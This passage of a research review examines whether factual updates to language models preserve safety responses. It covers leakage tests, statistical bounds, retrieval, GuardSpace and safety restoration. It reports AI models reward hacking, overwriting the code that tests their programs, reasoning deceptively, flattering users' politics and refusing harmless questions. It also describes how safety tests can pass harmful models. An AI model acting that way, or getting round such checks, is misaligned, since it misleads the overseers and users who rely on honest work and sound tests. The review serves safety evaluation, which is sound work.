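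The documents about a well-behaved Claude reduced reward hacking but, as the last column shows, increased the XL model's reasoning about reward. Hu and colleagues trace this to documents saying that following the user's intentions is the best way to maximise reward. The model behaved better, but for a worse reason. If it later met a task where cheating earned more reward, that reason would favour cheating. A test of behaviour alone would have shown only the improvement.

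Later training as an assistant weakened all these effects and removed the worst ones. Before this step, Haiku trained on the first set tried to overwrite the code that tested its programs in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the original model. Realistic assistant training reduced this to zero or close to zero. Deceptive reasoning also returned to normal, except under one kind of training, where it stayed at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Small differences in reward hacking and in flattering users' political views sometimes persisted.

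A model can also look normal after such training and still retain some of its effects. In a further experiment, models showed very little reward-seeking reasoning after assistant training. The researchers then trained them in a simple environment that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more, but those that had been trained on the documents about a reward-hacking Claude showed much more reward-seeking reasoning than the others.

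Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, use the same mechanism to improve safety. They trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, which is a developer's description of how its model should behave. This step came after pretraining and before the training that teaches the model to behave well. It substantially reduced agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions while working on its own. Two models given identical behaviour training could also adopt different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents discussed.

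The documents affected what the models learned from the examples that followed. A single refusal is compatible with many values, including kindness, obedience and fear of punishment, and a model that has read an explanation may generalise from the refusal differently. Li and colleagues intended their method to have this effect. But if a developer adds factual documents at the same stage, unchanged safety training may no longer produce the same values, particularly when some of the documents are about AI systems.

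A model can learn that developers update its knowledge. Wang and colleagues warn that if models come to expect people to alter their beliefs routinely, the models may trust what people tell them less. The researchers recommend caution outside research and suggest that a developer who implants false beliefs in a widely used model should tell the model so. A model that knew its developer sometimes trained it on falsehoods would have good reason to doubt the next update, even a true one, so its lower trust would not be damage or a misreading of the speaker.

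## What a formal requirement on updates could guarantee

A developer might want every update to make the model accept the new fact, keep its beliefs coherent, and leave all its safety responses exactly the same. If the model holds a bridge belief that makes one of those responses depend on the updated fact, no update can do all three. A workable requirement therefore has to relax at least one of these conditions.

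### Why the three demands conflict

Suppose the four-belief system also believes s→h, that it may give out instructions for compound C only if C is harmless. It thinks C is harmless and gives out the instructions when asked. A developer then updates it with ¬h and demands:

- **Acceptance:** The system believes ¬h.
- **Coherence:** Its beliefs are consistent and include everything they imply, and it gives out instructions only if it believes that it may.
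- **Frozen responses:** It responds to every safety-related request exactly as it did before.

News about chemistry is no reason to drop s→h, so the system keeps it. The conflict follows in three steps:

1. By Acceptance, the system believes ¬h. Together with s→h, this implies ¬s, so by Coherence it believes ¬s.
2. By Frozen responses, it still gives out the instructions, so by Coherence it believes s.
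3. It now believes both s and ¬s, which Coherence forbids.

The original bridge belief, h→s, does not produce this contradiction, because the system could have some other reason to believe s. It conflicts with the demands only if Coherence also forbids keeping a permission after losing the only reason for it. A developer would probably want this stronger requirement.

Someone who favours an immune core can drop Acceptance. If s and s→h were both in the core, the system would reject the claim that C is harmful. Someone who sees a language model as a database can drop Coherence, since nobody expects a database to act on its entries. Those who separate values from factual beliefs, as Lewis did, will drop Frozen responses, because the same values call for different behaviour once the facts change. Dropping Frozen responses is the best choice here, because a system without Acceptance never learns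 of the danger, and one without Coherence learns of it but still gives out the instructions.

Even r, the rule against helping to hurt people, can't be applied without knowing what hurts people. This is a problem for another option, which is to reject the bridge belief and insist on safety rules that depend on no facts.

### Freezing only the refusals

In this example the system had to withdraw a permission. A developer could avoid the conflict by freezing only the refusals, so that the model can become stricter but must still refuse everything it refused before.

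Requiring updates to preserve every refusal fails when a refusal rests on a factual mistake. Suppose the system won't tell nurses how to give a certain dose of a drug because it believes the dose is lethal. It then learns that this dose is the standard treatment for a poisoning. If it also believes that it must help nurses give standard treatments, Acceptance and Coherence require it to answer, but the requirement would keep it refusing, and a patient could die. Over many updates, the set of refused requests could grow but never shrink, and a model that refused everything would satisfy the requirement.

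Some refusals are safe to freeze. For example, the system should refuse to help someone who says they want to poison a neighbour, whatever it learns about compound C. To freeze only those refusals, the developer has to say which responses the new fact may affect.

### Three weaker requirements

Each of these requirements lets some safety responses change:

| Requirement | What the developer must supply | May the system stop giving out instructions for C? | What it can miss |
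|---|---|---|---|
| No change outside a declared scope | A list or rule that defines the scope | Yes, if the scope includes those requests | Damage inside the scope |
| No change in the ranking of outcomes | Full descriptions of outcomes and a way to find out how the model ranks them | Yes | Harm caused by false beliefs, or by values that were bad from the start |
| A limit on the rate of changed responses | A distribution of test prompts and a way to judge responses | Yes, if those requests are rare enough | Rare but serious failures |

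### Declaring the scope in advance

Let E be the set of inputs that the update may affect. The old and new models must make the same decision on every input outside E. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines model editing this way, as an optimisation problem that keeps all out-of-scope outputs unchanged. This requirement is the equivalent, for a model's responses, of declaring which beliefs are irrelevant to one another.

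In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) turn the requirement into a test that allows a small rate of out-of-scope changes, which they call leakage. The developer has to fix the scope E before training, because otherwise they could define it afterwards as whatever changed and report no leakage. The developer also has to report how much of the model's traffic E covers, since no change can count as leakage if E includes everything. Regulators have begun to rely on declarations of this kind. The EU AI Act exempts changes from reassessment if the developer determined them in advance in the initial assessment.

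Usama and Qadir measured leakage on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. These are some results for Qwen2.5 7B, trained with LoRA:

| Update | Questions in scope | Leakage | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 18.4% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Legal questions | 11.1% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| 400 false facts, mixed with 400 true ones | 2.2% | 12.1% | 2.8% |

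Training on the false facts without the true ones changed 98.1% of out-of-scope answers, while rerunning the original model with its questions grouped differently changed only 0.7%. Accuracy is a poor indicator of leakage. After the medical update, accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, even though 7.7% of the answers there switched between right and wrong.

Anchoring adds a penalty during training for departing from the original model's answers on a sample of ordinary prompts. Any guarantee has to come from testing the finished model on other prompts, because the penalty only discourages such departures. All three anchored models in the table passed a test for leakage below 5%, but that limit is far too loose for requests about nerve agents. The method also failed on open-ended chat, where rerunning the unchanged model altered the substance of 11–21% of responses. Refusal is easier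 to test, because a response can usually be scored as a refusal or not.

Limits on leakage add up over a series of updates. A hundred updates limited to 1% each have a total limit of 100%, which rules out nothing. Actual drift can be much smaller than the limit. After four successive anchored updates, Qwen's answers outside all the declared scopes had changed by 4.3%, compared with 19.0% without anchoring.

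The scope can be wrong. If the developer includes questions about C's toxicity but forgets to include requests for the instructions, the system has to keep giving out the instructions to satisfy the requirement. If the scope includes everything about C, the system could start helping people use C as a poison without violating the requirement.

### Keeping the ranking of outcomes

The second requirement is closest to what developers mean by keeping a model's values. If the original model ranks one fully described outcome above another, the updated model must do the same. Its behaviour can still change as its factual beliefs change.

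Answers to ordinary requests don't reveal this ranking, because they also depend on what the model believes. A developer could get around this by stating the facts in the prompt. Take the assistant that values helping at 1 and harm at −w. If the prompt gives the probability of harm as p, helping is worth 1 − wp, so the assistant should switch from helping to refusing at

p = 1/w.

Suppose the original model switches at a stated probability of 1% and the updated model switches at 10%. Then the weight on harm has fallen from 100 to 10, regardless of either model's beliefs about compound C.

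This works only if the model accepts the stated probability and chooses as it would in a real case. It also needs outcomes that both models can describe, and an update can remove those descriptions, as it does for de Blanc's agents. Even a perfect result would not make the model safe, because a model that had bad values before the update would keep them.

### Bounding the rate of changed responses

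The third requirement can be applied without a theory of what the model believes or values. *RADE* (2026) defines drift between two versions of a system as the probability that they choose different outcomes, such as answering or declining, for the same request. A change is not necessarily a failure, so someone has to inspect the requests where the outcomes differ. The measure also misses changes in content when both versions answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests after each change and looking for problems such as weakened refusals, without requiring identical text.

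Suppose a failure means that the updated model helps with a request it should still refuse. If it fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model fails on none of 3,000 prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is just under 0.1%. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.16%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million prompts without a failure.

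The limit applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks about nerve agents, and the updated model always helps with those. A sample of 3,000 prompts has a 74% chance of including no nerve agent prompts. The limit would still be correct, since the overall failure rate is only 0.01%, but the model would be dangerous. An attacker can also choose to ask about nerve agents every time.

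The developer should therefore test each dangerous subject separately. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show that a developer who releases a model only if it passes on every subject can use the ordinary 5% threshold for each. An unsafe model is unsafe on at least one subject and has at most a 5% chance of passing that subject's test. Testing ten subjects with 3,000 prompts each would take 30,000 prompts.

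The prompts also have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are a hundred rewordings each of 30 requests, and the model treats all rewordings of a request alike, the developer has in effect run 30 tests, and the limit is about 9.5%.

Some ways of using test results make the guarantee worthless:

- **Releasing a model because no test found significant harm.** The less data there is, the easier this is to pass. In a simulation with 32 subjects and 512 examples of each, Zhang, Wu and Qian made a model slightly worse on one subject than their tolerance allowed. This rule released it 99.7% of the time. A rule that required evidence of safety released it 2.6% of the time.
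- **Trying many models on the same test data.** When they searched 100 harmful models for one that passed, they released a harmful model 97.5% of the time. Correcting for the number of models reduced this to 3.0%.
- **Checking repeatedly and stopping at a good moment.** In Usama and Qadir's simulation, an ordinary test checked after every five prompts wrongly passed 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the limit.

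Usama and Qadir give a test that allows repeated checks. By their formula, it would need at most 3,688 prompts without a failure to establish a 0.1% limit on the failure rate, instead of 2,995 for a single check. The increase is small given that it lets testers stop early.

### Keeping new facts outside the weights

If a developer supplies new facts as text in the prompt, the weights don't change, so the model's responses without that text are guaranteed to stay the same, apart from small numerical differences between runs. The guarantee doesn't cover responses to prompts that contain the text, the ones the update is for.

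Even harmless text can weaken refusals. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that a single retrieved document could significantly change a model's safety behaviour, and that models answered more harmful questions as the number of documents grew, though almost all the documents were safe. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also found more harmful and biased responses with retrieval, but attributed this mainly to the presence of retrieved text rather than its accuracy or the depth of retrieval. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) points out that earlier work had not tested whether it matters how a model receives the same text.

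Retrieval can also make a model too cautious. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* that harmful passages in the retrieved text led models to refuse harmless questions.

Surveys disagree about how much control retrieval offers. Wang, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Your Own Knowledge*, say it gives precise control, while Zhang and colleagues, in their study of knowledge editing, say it lacks fine-grained control. Both have a point, because developers can decide exactly which documents are available but not what the model does with them. Developers therefore still have to run the safety tests with retrieval switched on.

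### Routing questions to a separate memory

Some editing methods store new facts in extra weights and use them only when a question seems relevant. WISE, as described in *HoReN* (2026), copies one weight matrix and edits the copy. It sends a token through the copy if the token's activation crosses a learned threshold, and through the original matrix otherwise. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) compares a question's pattern of activations with the patterns stored for earlier edits. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) gives each edit its own small module, so a developer can undo one edit without disturbing the others.

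If the router sends an entire question and its answer through the original weights, the update cannot change the response. Out-of-scope responses therefore change no more often than the router uses the new memory by mistake. This makes testing easier, because the developer can count routing mistakes without judging any answers. If none of 3,000 independent safety prompts reaches the new memory, the developer can be 95% confident that the update changes fewer than 0.1% of responses to such prompts.

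It is hard to choose which questions the router should treat as relevant to an update. *LadderEdit* (2026) sets its thresholds on separate validation data and freezes them before testing. But according to *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026), no single rule for relevance works everywhere, and the boundary that scores best varies by benchmark. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, a router that used another model to judge relevance had no leakage by construction, but it lost 10–25% of the intended change because the judge recognised only 63–77% of the questions in scope.

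For safety, failing to send a relevant question to the memory can be worse than sending an irrelevant one there. "How do I make compound C?" contains nothing about whether C is harmful, so the router may send it to the original weights. The system would then answer as if C were still harmless. A router that preserved every old response would also preserve this unsafe one.

### Protecting the responses to harmful prompts

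A developer can also add harmful prompts to the inputs for which training must not change the model's behavior. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called GuardSpace. It runs a few hundred harmful prompts through the model and uses a null-space projection to stop later training from changing how each layer processes them. It also freezes the parts of the weights that matter most for these prompts.

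They trained Llama 2 7B on maths problems and measured how often its responses to new malicious prompts were unsafe:

| Training data | Original model | LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 2.4% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| Maths with 10% unsafe examples | 2.4% | 56.0% | 3.6% |

Most of the protection came from the projection. Without it, the figure in the bottom row was 52.0%. Using more harmful prompts also reduced the share of unsafe responses, from 24.8% with 120 prompts to about 4–6% with more than 220.

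The optimisation constraint provides this guarantee only for the sampled prompts, while protection for other harmful prompts has only been observed in tests. Even for the sampled prompts, the guarantee is exact only if they leave some directions unused. AlphaEdit lacks such directions and has to approximate them. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) found that the resulting damage to protected knowledge grew over 2,000 edits and often exceeded the damage from MEMIT, which has no such constraint. GuardSpace may have the same problem, since a few hundred prompts can easily contain more tokens than a layer has dimensions.

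Protecting facts does not protect refusals indefinitely either. Suresh and Hariharan tested models edited with AlphaEdit on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that only sound unsafe. Llama 3 8B's score held until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt constraints based only on the starting point. It assumes that safety depends on a few sensitive directions, that training initially avoids them, and that the curvature of the training objective then bends the path of training towards them. Under these conditions, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time t. The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, so early in training it grows at least as fast as t⁴, a rate at which doubling the training time multiplies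 the loss of safety by sixteen.

The theorem is a strong objection to checking only that training starts in a safe direction, and a weaker one to GuardSpace, which applies its projection throughout training. This protects the sampled prompts, but the training path could still curve towards directions that matter for other prompts.

### Restoring safety after training

A developer can repair the damage instead of preventing it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training until it refused every request in a harmful test set. After they retrained all its weights on 100 ordinary, harmless examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 85.7% of the requests. Training on 10 safety examples brought the rate back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

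The model had apparently not forgotten which requests were harmful. Starting its answers with an apology reduced unsafe responses from 85.7% to 34.9% without changing any weights. In a second version of the model, with far more safety training, replacing the final-layer activations with those from before the harmless training restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. The harmless training also cut the first version's score on a general exam from 66.5% to 52.5%. The damage in these experiments was therefore unusually severe, and a gentler update might need less repair.

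Other methods avoid collecting new safety data for each model. Wu and colleagues extract a "safety vector" from a safely trained model with the same architecture and add it to the weights of the retrained model. On medical questions, this reduced unsafe responses to 0.2%, compared with 4.8% for the best earlier method, and gave more useful answers. *SafeGene* (2026) proposes a reusable safety module for models that developers update repeatedly.

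Restoration can also bring back behaviour that should have changed. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method for steering a model back towards the safety behaviour of its original version. If that version treated C as harmless, its behaviour is the wrong target for requests about C. The developer needs safety examples that reflect the new facts, including requests that the model used to refuse but that are now acceptable.

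The repair may also disturb the new facts. *DNAlign* (2026) tries to prevent such damage by keeping its safety interventions out of the directions that neutral prompts use. But the repair is meant to improve responses to harmful prompts in general, and it trains or adjusts the model on only some of them, so its guarantee comes entirely from testing. The developer has to test the repaired model on prompts not used in the repair and check again that the new facts are intact.
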